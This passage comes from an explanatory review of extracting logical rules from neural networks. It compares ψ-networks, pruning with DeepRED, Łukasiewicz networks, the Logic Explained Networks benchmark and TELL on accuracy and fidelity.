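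They also tested this version on 6,103 photographs from PASCAL-Part, where the ψ-network raised the classifier's F1 score by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Giving the ψ-network more than one hidden layer improved neither the classifier nor the rules.

### Rules about objects and faces

*Human-Driven FOL Explanations of Deep Learning* used a larger PASCAL-Part set of 10,103 photographs, 506 of them for testing. Of its 64 classes, 16 are whole objects and the rest are parts. An existing image-recognition network, ResNet50, converted each photograph into 2,048 numbers, and a classifier with 100 hidden neurons turned these into class scores. For the IF and IFF aims, each of the 16 objects had its own ψ-network, with one or two hidden layers of ten neurons. For mutual information, there was a single ψ-network with 10 to 50 outputs and at most one hidden layer. The fan-in was 2 throughout.

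The second data set was CelebA, which contains more than 200,000 celebrity portraits labelled with 40 attributes, such as "wavy hair" and "young". Ciravegna and colleagues added five opposites, such as "old" for "young", and asked for rules about these five pairs. In both data sets, they labelled only a few training images of each class and left the rest unlabelled. The table gives the classifier's F1 score on the test images as a percentage, averaged over classes and five runs.

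| Data set | Labels per class | Classifier alone | Mutual information | IF | IFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 10 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 57.1 |
| PASCAL-Part | 100 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 63.9 |
| CelebA | 25 | 54.7 | 55.0 | 56.1 | 55.1 |
| CelebA | 100 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 60.5 |

Every aim improved the average score, but by only 0.1 to 1.5 points. Some of these gains are too small to mean much. For example, the IFF gain on PASCAL-Part with 10 labels is 0.1 points, while the baseline's standard deviation across runs is 0.3. The IF and IFF aims also didn't consistently help the classes the rules were about more than the other classes.

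The ψ-network could use the unlabelled images, but the classifier trained without it learned only from the labelled ones. The experiments therefore don't show whether learning rules is better than other ways of using unlabelled images, but they suggest that attaching a heavily pruned ψ-network doesn't make the classifier worse.

Many of the extracted rules are sensible. The IF rule for bicycles requires a saddle or a handlebar, which motorbikes also have. The IFF rule has to exclude motorbikes, so it also requires a chainwheel. The IFF rule for horses is "hoof AND (ear OR neck)".

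Other rules are strange:

- A photograph contains a dog if and only if it contains a muzzle and a paw but no table and no train head. Under this rule, a dog lying beside a table isn't a dog.
- If a photograph contains a boat, it doesn't contain a bottle, cat, coach, left side, paw, wheel or wing. This may be true of most boat photographs, but it would be equally true of a photograph of an empty field.
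- A person is bald if and only if their hair is not black, brown, straight or wavy. A blond person with tight curls would count as bald.
- Every portrait shows at least one of ten attributes, which include both "beard" and "NOT beard". Like "beard OR NOT beard" in the earlier example, this is true whatever the portrait shows.

Another global rule for CelebA includes both "NOT female" and "NOT male". Since the researchers defined "female" as the opposite of "male", this rule is true of every correctly labelled portrait. A program could remove both kinds of rule by checking each rule for an attribute and its negation, or for a pair of attributes defined as opposites.

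The F1 scores measure the classifier, not the rules, so they can't be used to judge whether the strange rules are faithful. Neither of the 2020 papers reports how often a rule agrees with its ψ-network, or how often the ψ-network agrees with the class score it is supposed to explain. The "no table" condition for dogs might reflect how the classifier really behaves, perhaps because few training photographs show dogs near tables, or it could be a side effect of pruning or rounding.

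The difference matters for a rule such as "male if and only if no lipstick and no necklace", which Ciravegna and colleagues extracted from CelebA. If the rule is faithful, the classifier will probably mistake many women who wear neither for men. If it isn't, we might try to correct a fault that the classifier doesn't have. This would be easy to check by applying the rule and both networks to the test images and counting the disagreements.

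The experiments also don't measure any loss from pruning, because they include no unpruned ψ-network. We can't judge the quality of a typical rule either, since both papers print only a selection. The first paper describes its PASCAL-Part rules as examples of the best ones, all from a single run.

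## Does pruning help recover rules that are known in advance?

It is hard to say whether "no table" is a mistake in a rule about dogs, because nobody knows what rule the image classifier follows. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a rule first, training a network to reproduce it, and checking whether extraction recovers it. They can compare the original and extracted rules on every row of the truth table and see whether the extracted rule is longer than necessary.

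González and colleagues did this with 20 Boolean functions. *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks* (González, 2017) describes the same experiments in more detail.

### The functions and the networks

Nineteen of the functions were random combinations of AND, OR and NOT. The twentieth was parity, which is 1 when an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. The functions had 6 to 14 inputs, so their truth tables had 64 to 16,384 rows. González simplified each function before training and dropped any input that did not affect its output. Otherwise, pruning would have had an unfair advantage, because it is good at removing irrelevant inputs.

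Each network had three hidden layers, with 12, 7 and 2 neurons for a function with six inputs. The activation function was the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve like the sigmoid but running from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Each network was trained on the whole truth table until it made no errors, so accuracy and fidelity were the same.

To extract the rules, González and colleagues used DeepRED, an algorithm that Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen introduced in 2016. It uses decision trees instead of truth tables. DeepRED runs examples through the network, records every neuron's output, and uses C4.5 to build a tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. The tree tests whether particular neurons' outputs are above a cut-off, such as 0.5. For each test, DeepRED builds another tree that predicts the result from the layer before, and it repeats this back to the inputs.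 It then substitutes the rules into one another and deletes contradictions and repetitions. C4.5 chooses the cut-offs, so DeepRED may test the same neuron several times with different cut-offs.

### Pruning where connections are densest

The pruning method removes one connection at a time and ignores the size of the weights. For each connection, it counts how many others it has already removed from the two neurons that the connection joins. It next removes the connection with the lowest count, which spreads the cuts across the network, and retrains in blocks of 1,000 epochs. If accuracy returns to within 1% of the original, the connection stays removed. Otherwise, the method restores it and never tries to remove it again.

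Like Setiono's method, this one limits the loss of accuracy, not the number of inputs to each neuron. It uses pruning without the usual L1 penalty, so the experiments test only the effect of pruning. On average, it removed 91% of the connections.

The rules that described the hidden neurons became much shorter. One of the functions was

(K AND Q AND T) OR (R AND NOT K AND NOT M AND NOT P AND NOT T)

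DeepRED recovered the function exactly from the original network, but the rules for all the layers contained 43 conditions. Two hidden neurons had rules with 28 literals between them but contributed only the literal T to the final rule. From a retrained network, DeepRED recovered the same function with 16 conditions. No rule for a neuron in the first hidden layer had more than two literals, and a reader can easily follow how "K AND Q" joins with "T" to make the first half of the function. This network had also undergone polarisation, an extra training step described below.

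Pruning made little difference to the accuracy of the final rule when DeepRED had the whole truth table. DeepRED recovered almost all the functions with at least 95% accuracy, with or without pruning.

### Extraction from part of the truth table

Pruning mattered more when DeepRED was given only some of the rows. The table shows average accuracy on the remaining rows for the 19 functions other than parity, calculated from González's results. The C4.5 column is for a tree built from the rows DeepRED was given, without the network.

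| Rows available | C4.5 | DeepRED, original network | DeepRED, pruned network | DeepRED, polarised and pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.9% | 83.2% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 25% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 95.4% | 95.9% | 96.6% | 96.8% |

With a quarter of the rows, the pruned networks beat C4.5 on 14 of the 20 functions, tied on four and lost on two. González and colleagues report this as 16 wins because they split ties equally between the two methods. One of the 14 wins was on parity, where both methods did worse than guessing. Without pruning, DeepRED was not significantly better than C4.5 for any amount of data.

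The comparison shows that a pruned network's hidden neurons contain information about the missing rows in a form that DeepRED can use. A black-box method could have obtained the same information by running the network on those rows. The results don't show that pruned networks learn better from scarce data, because only the extraction step had fewer rows. The networks were trained on the whole truth table, and the pruning procedure used accuracy on every row to decide which connections to keep.

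### Why parity failed

When DeepRED had the whole truth table for parity, its best rule was 90.2% correct. That rule came from a pruned network, and DeepRED got acceptable results only from pruned networks. On unseen rows, every version scored below 50%, and accuracy fell as DeepRED was given more data. Rules from the pruned network were right on 46% of unseen rows when DeepRED had a tenth of the table, 42% with a quarter and 38% with half.

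This happens because C4.5 chooses the single input that best predicts the output, but in parity no single input predicts anything. If some rows are missing, C4.5 finds accidental patterns in the others, and these patterns are wrong about the missing rows. Suppose it is trained on three rows of XOR, which is parity with two inputs: 0, 0 gives 0, while 0, 1 and 1, 0 both give 1. It learns that an input of 1 means an output of 1, so it predicts 1 for the missing row 1, 1, where the correct output is 0.

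The networks themselves could learn parity from part of the data if that part was large enough. When González trained new networks on 90% of the rows, they classified 92% of the remaining rows correctly.

DeepRED can succeed on parity if the network has the right structure. Zilke and colleagues built a parity network by hand that combined the eight inputs in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on, so that no neuron had more than two inputs. From 150 of the 256 rows, DeepRED extracted a rule that was right on all the others, while C4.5 alone did no better than chance. Each of DeepRED's trees had to describe only one neuron, so the rows had to cover only the four combinations of that neuron's two inputs, not all 256 combinations of the original eight.

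This result was one of González and colleagues' reasons for trying pruning, but their networks were too shallow to reach the same structure. A single neuron can't compute XOR, so each round of pairing takes two layers. Eight inputs need three rounds, which take six layers of neurons including the output layer, and their networks had four. A small fan-in therefore helps only if the network is deep enough to build the function from small pieces.

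### Pruned neurons need more than one cut-off

González and colleagues also tested a simpler form of extraction in which every hidden neuron had a single cut-off at 0, the middle of its range. This is equivalent to booleanisation. The rules from unpruned networks did not become significantly less accurate, but those from pruned networks became much worse.

González and colleagues' explanation is that pruning concentrates the network's logic in fewer neurons, so each neuron's output has to distinguish more than two cases. In the 16-condition example, one neuron's output is above 0.88 when the second half of the function is true, at or below −0.99 when the first half is true, and in between when neither is. The next layer has to separate both extremes from the middle, which a single cut-off can't do.

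To counter this, they polarised the networks, which means training the neurons to give outputs close to −1 or 1. Ishikawa's penalty on hidden outputs had the same purpose. For each hidden neuron, let r be the average absolute value of its output over all the examples. The penalty is

0.99 · ln(0.99/r) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/(1 − r))

The penalty is 0.64 when r is 0.5, 0.07 when r is 0.9 and zero when r is 0.99. Training starts without the penalty and increases its weight step by step until accuracy falls or the outputs are extreme enough. The penalty stays in the loss during pruning. A neuron that always outputs the same extreme value also avoids the penalty, so only the ordinary loss keeps the neurons informative.

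The table gives averages over the 20 networks, again calculated from González's results.

| | Original | Pruned | Polarised and pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | 0% | 91% | 57% |
| Average distance of hidden outputs from 0 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The 0.47 probably overstates the effect of pruning on the neurons still in use. For example, one network with 534 connections lost 98% of them, which left about 11 connections for 36 hidden neurons. Most of those neurons had no inputs, so their output was constant, but they still counted towards the average. The drop in accuracy with a single cut-off is better evidence that the surviving neurons convey more than two states.

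With polarisation, a single cut-off at 0 no longer reduced accuracy significantly, although DeepRED found no usable rule with that cut-off for one of the 20 functions. Polarisation also meant that pruning could remove far fewer connections. The intermediate rules were still not significantly more complex than those from networks with pruning alone, because a decision tree can ignore inputs that have little influence. The extra connections would matter more for a method that lists truth tables.

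In a newer approach, Elser and Lal (2026), in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions*, train networks in which every neuron outputs exactly −1 or 1 from the start. Their method searches for weights and outputs that satisfy a set of constraints, rather than minimising a loss. For example, each neuron's output must be the one its inputs and weights produce. They prove that, with suitable settings, the resulting networks are sparse and equivalent to networks of simple logic gates.

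### Networks whose weights spell out a formula

Another way to avoid rounding errors is to use a logic that allows truth values between 0 and 1. Łukasiewicz logic defines its operations as follows:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
- x OR y = min(1, x + y)
- IF x THEN y = min(1, 1 − x + y)

These agree with ordinary logic when x and y are 0 or 1. If x is 0.7 and y is 0.6, "x AND y" is 0.3 and "x OR y" is 1.

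A neuron can compute these operations exactly if its activation function leaves totals between 0 and 1 unchanged and sets lower totals to 0 and higher totals to 1. With two weights of 1, a bias of −1 gives AND and a bias of 0 gives OR. Weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of 0 give "x AND NOT y". The weights and biases directly specify the formula, so one layer's rounded outputs match the next layer's inputs.

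The difficulty is getting every weight to end up at −1, 0 or 1. Even then, some neurons match no formula of this kind. For example, a neuron with on/off inputs, weights of −1, 1 and 1, and a bias of 0 computes "at least two of NOT x₁, x₂ and x₃". The nearest formulas that Leandro found in *Reverse Engineering and Symbolic Knowledge Extraction on Łukasiewicz Logics Using Neural Networks* (2009) are each wrong on one of the eight rows of its truth table.

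In that work, Leandro nudged the weights towards whole numbers during training and then pruned the network with Optimal Brain Surgeon. The method recovered several planted formulas exactly, including one with six variables. But it started again with a new network whenever an attempt failed, so these successes don't show how often a single attempt works.

Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, reports the success rate over ten attempts for each of three training methods:

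- **Levenberg–Marquardt** uses information about the curvature of the loss to take larger and better-aimed steps than gradient descent. The weights may or may not end up close to whole numbers.
- **Straight-through estimation** computes the network's output with rounded weights but applies each update to an unrounded copy. The final weights are always −1, 0 or 1.
- **The proximal method** first trains the network as usual. For the last 35% of training, it adds an L1 penalty and a second penalty that is zero when a weight is −1, 0 or 1.

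Leandro tested them on the truth tables of two short formulas. The F1 scores are averages over the ten attempts.

| Method | x₁ AND (IF x₃ THEN x₆) | (IF x₄ THEN x₆) AND (IF x₆ THEN x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Levenberg–Marquardt | Exact in 1 of 10 | Exact in 5 of 10, F1 0.72 |
| Straight-through estimation | F1 0.27 | F1 0.55 |
| Proximal (with L1) | F1 0.15, often constant | Constant 0 in 10 of 10 |

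Both formulas have only three variables, so a success rate of one in ten is poor. A user who has the whole truth table can easily detect a failed attempt and try again. With noisy data, it is much harder to know when to stop.

On MONK-3, another problem with a planted rule, Leandro's best Levenberg–Marquardt network gave the formula "NOT (body shape OR jacket colour)", which was right on 97.2% of the test examples. Leandro attributes the remaining errors to noise in the data. But the published rule is true when the jacket is not blue and the body is not octagonal, or when the jacket is green and the figure holds a sword. The first part alone is wrong on 12 of the 432 test examples, or 2.8%, which matches the formula's error rate. The formula therefore appears to have missed the second part of the rule, which the accuracy score alone would not reveal.

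### Why the L1-based method collapsed

In all ten attempts on the second formula, the proximal method produced a network that always output 0. The formula is true for half of the possible on/off inputs, so these networks were wrong on half of them. Leandro attributes this to the L1 penalty removing useful weights before the other penalty can pull them to −1 or 1.

The shape of the second penalty supports this. For a weight w, the two penalties add

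λ₁|w| + λ₂w²(1 − w²)

to the loss. The second term peaks at w = 0.71, so it pulls any smaller positive weight towards 0, in the same direction as L1. Above 0.71 it pulls towards 1, but L1 still pulls the other way. If λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, the combined pull is towards 0 for every positive weight below about 0.88. If λ₁ is more than twice λ₂, it is towards 0 even for a weight of 1.

Only the network's errors can keep the penalties from shrinking a weight, and the method multiplies both penalties by ten near the end of training. Once all the weights are zero, the output is constant. Leandro searched a wide range of penalty strengths on six standard data sets and reports that the method still collapsed on five.

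An L1 penalty doesn't necessarily have this effect. The ψ-network's weights can settle at any size, so a useful connection doesn't have to reach 1 to survive. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) also used an L1 penalty, with a λ of 0.001, on networks built from logical operations. It tested whether the method could recover the rules of four Boolean networks, which are systems of on/off variables where a rule sets each variable's next value. With 16% of the data, the method predicted more than 97% of the values correctly on all four, and with 40% it identified the planted rules.

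## What does a small fan-in cost in accuracy and fidelity?

Real data has no known rule to recover, so researchers have to rely on accuracy and fidelity. The main such comparison for the ψ-network is the benchmark in *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna et al., 2021; journal version 2023).

### The benchmark

The benchmark has four main classification tasks:

- **MIMIC-II** contains the records of 32,536 intensive-care patients. From 90 on/off features, the network predicts whether a patient will recover or die within 28 days of admission.
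- **V-Dem** describes the political systems of 202 countries since 1789. One network predicts 82 indices, such as freedom of expression, from 483 detailed indicators. A second network uses the indices to decide whether a country is an electoral democracy.
- **MNIST even/odd** consists of handwritten digits. An image classifier gives each image ten scores, one per digit, and the network decides from these whether the digit is even or odd.
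- **CUB** consists of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A classifier detects 108 visual attributes, such as the shape of the bill, and the network names the species.

Ciravegna and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, except on CUB, where they used five folds because one of the rival methods needed about three hours per fold.

The comparison covered three designs, all trained with an L1 penalty. The ψ-network limits the number of inputs to each neuron, and its final rule comes from substituting the neurons' rules into one another.

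The μ-network limits only the inputs to the network as a whole. Its first layer has a strong L1 penalty, and the milder pruning method then deletes entire input concepts. A single truth table relates the remaining concepts to the final output, so extraction rounds the concepts and the output but nothing in between.

With the ReLU network, the method prunes separately for each example, and the network itself loses no connections. For any one patient, the ReLU neurons with negative totals output 0 and the others only pass on weighted sums, so the network reduces to one weighted sum of the concepts and a final sigmoid. If that sum is 4 · stroke + 3 · old age + 0.5 · low sodium − 5, the method keeps stroke and old age, because their weights are at least half as large as the largest, and turns their values into a term. It then joins the terms from different patients by OR. The weighted sum changes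 from patient to patient, so a term that explains one patient may be wrong about another.

The table gives the average results. Rule length is the number of literals in DNF, which the paper calls terms.

| Data set | Network | Model accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rule length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | ψ | 77.2% | 49.5% | 51.6% | 20.6 |
| | μ | 80.0% | 71.8% | 88.4% | 15.8 |
| | ReLU | 80.1% | 70.3% | 75.6% | 39.5 |
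| V-Dem | ψ | 89.8% | 67.1% | 69.7% | 5.4 |
| | μ | 90.4% | 88.2% | 94.7% | 9.1 |
| | ReLU | 92.1% | 90.2% | 96.4% | 18.4 |
| MNIST even/odd | ψ | 99.8% | 65.6% | 65.7% | 96.9 |
| | μ | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 80.5 |
| | ReLU | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 73.3 |
| CUB | ψ | 91.9% | 76.1% | 77.3% | 16.0 |
| | μ | 92.2% | 93.7% | 95.2% | 14.7 |
| | ReLU | 92.3% | 88.0% | 89.3% | 60.6 |

The model accuracy and rule accuracy columns use different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other. A decision tree is its own rule, so its fidelity is always 100%, yet the benchmark's trees scored 77.5% as models and 69.2% as rules on MIMIC-II, and 81.6% and 89.4% on CUB. A companion paper, *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), defines rule accuracy as an F1 score averaged over the classes, which would explain the mismatch. We can still compare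 networks fairly within one column.

### The network predicts well but its rules don't

Ciravegna and colleagues report only a small loss of accuracy for the ψ-network, although they write that strict pruning gives it poor classification accuracy. It is 2.8 percentage points less accurate than the μ-network on MIMIC-II, and trails it by less than one point on the other three data sets. On CUB, it is ten points more accurate than the decision trees.

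The gap in rule accuracy is far larger. The ψ-network's rules score 22 points below the μ-network's on MIMIC-II, 21 on V-Dem, 34 on MNIST and 18 on CUB. On MNIST, the ψ-network almost always classifies digits correctly as even or odd, but its rules match its output on only about two-thirds of them. On MIMIC-II, the rules match the network's output for 51.6% of patients, about the same as tossing a coin for each patient.

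Some of the rules also look wrong. One that the paper selects as among the best from MIMIC-II predicts death for any patient with a stroke, a high severity score or a normal first reading of blood urea nitrogen. Blood urea nitrogen is a test of kidney function, and a normal result is little reason to expect death. The μ-network's corresponding rule requires a stroke, old age and no atrial fibrillation.

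Low fidelity recurred when Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, trained the same kinds of network 15 times on each data set. They measured agreement with an F1 score and found fidelities of 58.4%, 60.3%, 69.6% and 75.4% for the ψ-network, in the order of the table.

The benchmark also includes Bayesian rule lists, which collect candidate rules from the data and select among them statistically, without a neural network. They had the most accurate rules on three of the four data sets (all except MIMIC-II) and, like trees, have perfect fidelity. However, they were slow to train, and their rules for MNIST averaged 1,352 literals. Someone who wants an accurate rule and doesn't need to train or explain a neural network should probably try such a method first.

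### How rounding can separate a network from its rules

Rounding the hidden neurons is a likely cause of the ψ-network's low fidelity. Suppose a hidden neuron has a bias of −1 and receives "fever" and "cough" with weights of 1.2 each. It sends its output, with a weight of 8, to a final neuron that has a bias of −5.4.

| Symptoms | Hidden output | Rounded | Final output | Network's answer | Rule's answer |
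|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.27 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.55 | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.80 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 1 |

The final neuron switches on only when the hidden output is above 0.675, so the network computes "fever AND cough". But extraction rounds the hidden output of 0.55 up to 1, so the hidden neuron's rule becomes "fever OR cough". The final neuron's rule is to copy the hidden neuron, so the extracted rule for the network is also "fever OR cough". If half of the patients have exactly one symptom, the rule's fidelity is 50%, even if the network classifies every patient correctly.

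A small change in the hidden bias, from −1 to −1.4, corrects the extracted rule. The hidden output for one symptom is then 0.45, which rounds to 0, so the rule becomes "fever AND cough". Both versions of the network classify the patients identically, so ordinary training does not favour either one.

Errors can grow from one layer to the next. For a patient with one symptom, the rule's value for the hidden neuron is 0.45 too high (1 instead of 0.55). After the final neuron, the error is 0.73 (1 instead of 0.27). Another layer would start with that error and add its own rounding errors.

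As a rough illustration, suppose that rounding gives each neuron's rule a 5% chance of error on any example, independently of the others. A three-layer network with a fan-in of 2 has up to seven neurons contributing to the output, and all seven rules are correct on about 70% of examples (0.95⁷). With a fan-in of 5, there are up to 31 neurons, and the figure falls to 20%. Fidelity would usually be higher, because some errors never reach the output. For example, if one input to an OR neuron is on, an error in another input doesn't change the neuron's output. Still, Ciravegna and colleagues advise using few hidden layers in a ψ-network to avoid problems when merging the rules.

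The benchmark doesn't test this explanation, because it doesn't report how close the hidden outputs were to 0.5 or compare the merged rules with a single truth table for the whole ψ-network. There is some indirect support. The features in MIMIC-II are already on/off, so rounding the inputs can't be the cause there. The μ-network, which doesn't round hidden outputs, has a fidelity 37 points higher on the same patients. González and colleagues also found that a single cut-off per neuron badly damaged the rules from pruned networks unless they had first polarised the neurons.

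In *Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors*, Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues (2025) call a function coherent if rounding its inputs first never changes its rounded output. The final neuron in the example isn't coherent, because rounding 0.55 to 1 changes its rounded output. The paper proves that a chain of coherent functions is also coherent. So if every neuron in a network were coherent, substituting the neurons' rules into one another would introduce no errors.

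They also trained a network on the Łukasiewicz OR, min(1, x + y), which isn't coherent. Inputs of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.4, which rounds to 0, while inputs of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.6, which rounds to 1. Both pairs of inputs round to 0 and 0, so one rule, "NOT x AND NOT y", would have to explain opposite outputs. The trained network was right on 88.4% of the test points, but its rules for the two classes matched it on only 67.1% and 75.7%. On XOR of rounded inputs, where an added penalty encouraged coherence, fidelity was 94.8%.

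That experiment demonstrates the mechanism but gives little evidence of how common it is, because the researchers chose test points around the region where rounding fails. It also tested rounded inputs, not the hidden neurons of a pruned network. The researchers then added an on/off input that marks the problem cases, which raised fidelity to 83.8%. The new rule, "x OR problem case", identifies where rounding fails but doesn't explain what the network does there.

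Rounding may not be the only cause. To keep rules short, logic explained networks can leave out terms that apply to few examples, and this can lower fidelity even when every term is correct. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) changes only this selection step. The standard method ranks terms by their individual accuracy, which can favour broad terms that raise many false alarms. The new method first keeps the terms whose detections are right at least as often as the network's, then moves this precision threshold up and down for as long as accuracy on held-back data improves. On a large collection of Windows programs, the resulting rules were more faithful than the standard ones and about as short. Part of the ψ-network's loss could come from a similar step, but it is hard to see why that would make it lose so much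 more than the μ-network.

### The case for the ψ-network

The ψ-network is the only one of the three designs in which a person can read every neuron. If a μ-network's rule looks wrong, there is no intermediate step to inspect. But the ψ-network's advantage depends on fidelity. If its neuron rules together match the network half of the time, a person can't use them to find where the network went wrong.

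Its rules are shorter than the decision trees' on every data set except MNIST, and on V-Dem they are the shortest of any method. But the μ-network's rules are even shorter on the other three data sets, so short rules don't require limiting every neuron.

The ψ-network did best at sorting digits into two groups that were not specified in advance. As in its first test, the inputs were 12 scores, one for each digit and one each for "even" and "odd", and it was trained on the mutual-information objective. All three designs separated even digits from odd ones, but only the ψ-network's descriptions of the split consistently used just the "even" and "odd" concepts.

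| Network | Model accuracy | Rule accuracy | Rule length | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 99.9% | 99.9% | 2.00 | 100% |
| μ | 94.9% | 95.4% | 2.30 | 35% |
| ReLU | 96.9% | 96.0% | 2.15 | 45% |

Consistency measures how often the same concepts appear in the rules from different runs. The ψ-network's rules had the form "Odd AND NOT Even", which has one more literal than necessary, since no odd digit is even. The task suits a small fan-in because two of the inputs already contain the answer. The mutual-information objective also favours outputs near 0 and 1, so rounding changes them little.

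The ψ-network also did relatively well in a test by Ragno and colleagues on the bird photographs. The inputs were 768 scores for how closely parts of a photograph resembled typical image patches that another network had learned. The ψ-network's fidelity was 86.2%, compared with 75.6% for the μ-network and 63.8% for the ReLU network, so a small fan-in doesn't always produce the least faithful rules.

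Finally, the benchmark doesn't test iterative pruning, because Ciravegna and colleagues pruned each neuron to its limit in a single step. Gradual pruning might recover some accuracy. They also didn't polarise the hidden neurons, and doing so might recover much of the fidelity.

### Choosing inputs by entropy

The same research group soon moved away from limiting every neuron. Barbiero and colleagues give each class its own first layer, which learns to select a few concepts, and leave the later layers unpruned. For each concept j, they add up the absolute values of its outgoing weights to get a score γⱼ. They then turn the scores into shares that add up to 1:

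αⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) / (e^(γ₁/τ) + … + e^(γₖ/τ))

Here k is the number of concepts, and a smaller τ gives the top concepts a larger share. One concept's share can grow only if others shrink. The layer divides every share by the largest one, then multiplies each concept by its rescaled share before passing it on. The training loss includes λ times the entropy of the shares, which is lowest when one concept has the entire share.

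Suppose three concepts have scores of 3, 2 and 0.5, and τ is 1. Their shares are 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and dividing each by the largest gives 1, 0.37 and 0.08. Only concepts with a value of at least 0.5 enter the truth table, so the rule uses the first concept alone.

In tests by Barbiero and colleagues, an L1 penalty on the scores didn't sufficiently penalise concepts unrelated to the class, while the entropy penalty shrank those concepts' scores to zero and left the relevant ones near 1.

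The entropy-based network classified about as well as an ordinary neural network. Its fidelity was 79.1% on MIMIC-II, 90.9% on V-Dem, 99.6% on MNIST and 99.9% on CUB. The ψ-network's fidelities in the same table are nearly identical to those in *Logic Explained Networks*, so they appear to come from the same runs and don't count as a second measurement.

Barbiero and colleagues attribute the improvement to looser constraints, since their network has no pruned weights and a penalty only on the shares. Looser constraints could explain better classification, but not why the ψ-network's predictions differ from those of its extracted rules. A more direct reason for the improvement may be that the entropy-based method, like the μ-network, never rounds hidden outputs.

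It has a different rounding problem. In the example, the second concept still reaches the network at 37% strength even though the rule leaves it out. If that concept sometimes changes the network's answer, the rule will be wrong in those cases. For the rule to be reliable, training has to push the shares close to 0 or 1, just as polarisation has to push hidden outputs to their extremes.

### TELL: reading the rule from the weights

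Ragno and colleagues instead designed TELL, a layer whose weights translate directly into a rule. The earlier example with weights of 5, 2 and 2 comes from their paper. TELL's weights cannot be negative, so the rule is the list of minimal sets of inputs that switch the neuron on.

To allow negations, the layer receives every input x together with its opposite, 1 − x. The neuron for "fever AND NOT cough" had weights of 4 and −4 and a bias of −2. We can rewrite its total as

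4 · fever + 4 · (1 − cough) − 6

Both weights are now positive, and the weighted sum exceeds 6 only when both conditions hold. Each weight is a gate between 0 and 1 multiplied by a scale that is always positive. A gate of 0 removes its input. An L1 penalty on the gates and a round of pruning keep the number of inputs small, which matters because the search for minimal sets can still take exponentially long in the worst case.

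Ragno and colleagues prove that the extracted rule exactly matches the layer's rounded output when the inputs are on/off. If the inputs are measurements, the layer learns cut-offs to convert them, and an entropy penalty pushes each converted value towards 0 or 1.

One test of the cut-offs used a planted rule on five random numbers between 0 and 1, "x₁ > 0.5 AND (x₂ > 0.2 OR x₃ > 0.7)". The best TELL network found the correct structure, with cut-offs of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. The best ψ-network found only "x₁ > 0.5". The comparison favours TELL because the other logic explained networks round every input at 0.5, so they can't express cut-offs of 0.2 or 0.7.

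The next table gives the average fidelity in Ragno and colleagues' 15 runs on each of the benchmark's data sets.

| Network | MIMIC-II | V-Dem | MNIST even/odd | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | 58.4% | 60.3% | 69.6% | 75.4% |
| μ | 91.2% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| ReLU | 75.3% | 85.5% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Entropy-based | 71.5% | 87.4% | 41.0% | 97.6% |
| TELL | 96.2% | 97.6% | 100.0% | 98.0% |

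On each data set, the accuracies of all five networks were within three points of one another, so accuracy alone gave little reason to choose between them. The μ-network was nearly as faithful as TELL on V-Dem and MNIST. The entropy-based network's fidelity on MNIST was 41.0%, far below the 99.6% that its developers reported. Neither paper explains the difference, which is a reason to be cautious about any single fidelity figure.

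TELL's fidelity falls short of 100% because each class has a separate output. The network predicts the class with the highest output, but an example can satisfy the rules for two classes, or for none. When Ragno and colleagues compared each output with its own rule, the two agreed perfectly.

The guarantee covers only one layer. Each TELL output is a single neuron, so a function such as "exactly one of the two symptoms" needs a second layer, and substituting one layer's rules into the next brings back the rounding problem. TELL's steeper sigmoid makes intermediate outputs rarer but doesn't eliminate them. In the two-stage V-Dem task, Ragno and colleagues measured only the second stage's rules.

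### Later methods

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes networks trained under constraints that make their neurons easier to round, such as the ψ-network, from networks whose neurons are designed as logical operators. Several recent methods belong to the second group, including *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, which combines AND, OR and NOT neurons with biases that allow for unobserved influences. Its models learned useful rules from medical and industrial tables and from the Boolean networks described earlier.

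Leandro used connections that skip a layer to make Łukasiewicz networks deeper. A neuron at the end of each block adds the block's input to the block's result, with both weights fixed at 1. With a bias of −1 or 0, this neuron is an exact AND or OR, whatever the block computes. The neurons inside the block still need weights of −1, 0 or 1 to be exact. Of the three training methods, straight-through estimation had the best overall accuracy on six standard data sets.

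Another response is to stop substituting rules layer by layer. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) argues that this substitution scales poorly and was designed mainly for fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. It instead builds rules directly from the activity of selected neurons. On small benchmarks, its rules were more compact than those of earlier methods and had strong fidelity.

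TELL has also been used to explain other networks. In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) train a TELL layer to imitate part of a graph neural network, which classifies objects such as molecules from their parts and the links between them. The resulting rules refer to the presence of particular substructures, and they were more faithful than those of existing techniques. TELL's proof guarantees only that the rules match the TELL layer, so their fidelity to the original network still has to be measured. *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, 2025) describes a second model that avoids the imitation step by deriving rules for its own decisions.

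## Is it better to fix the fan-in before training?

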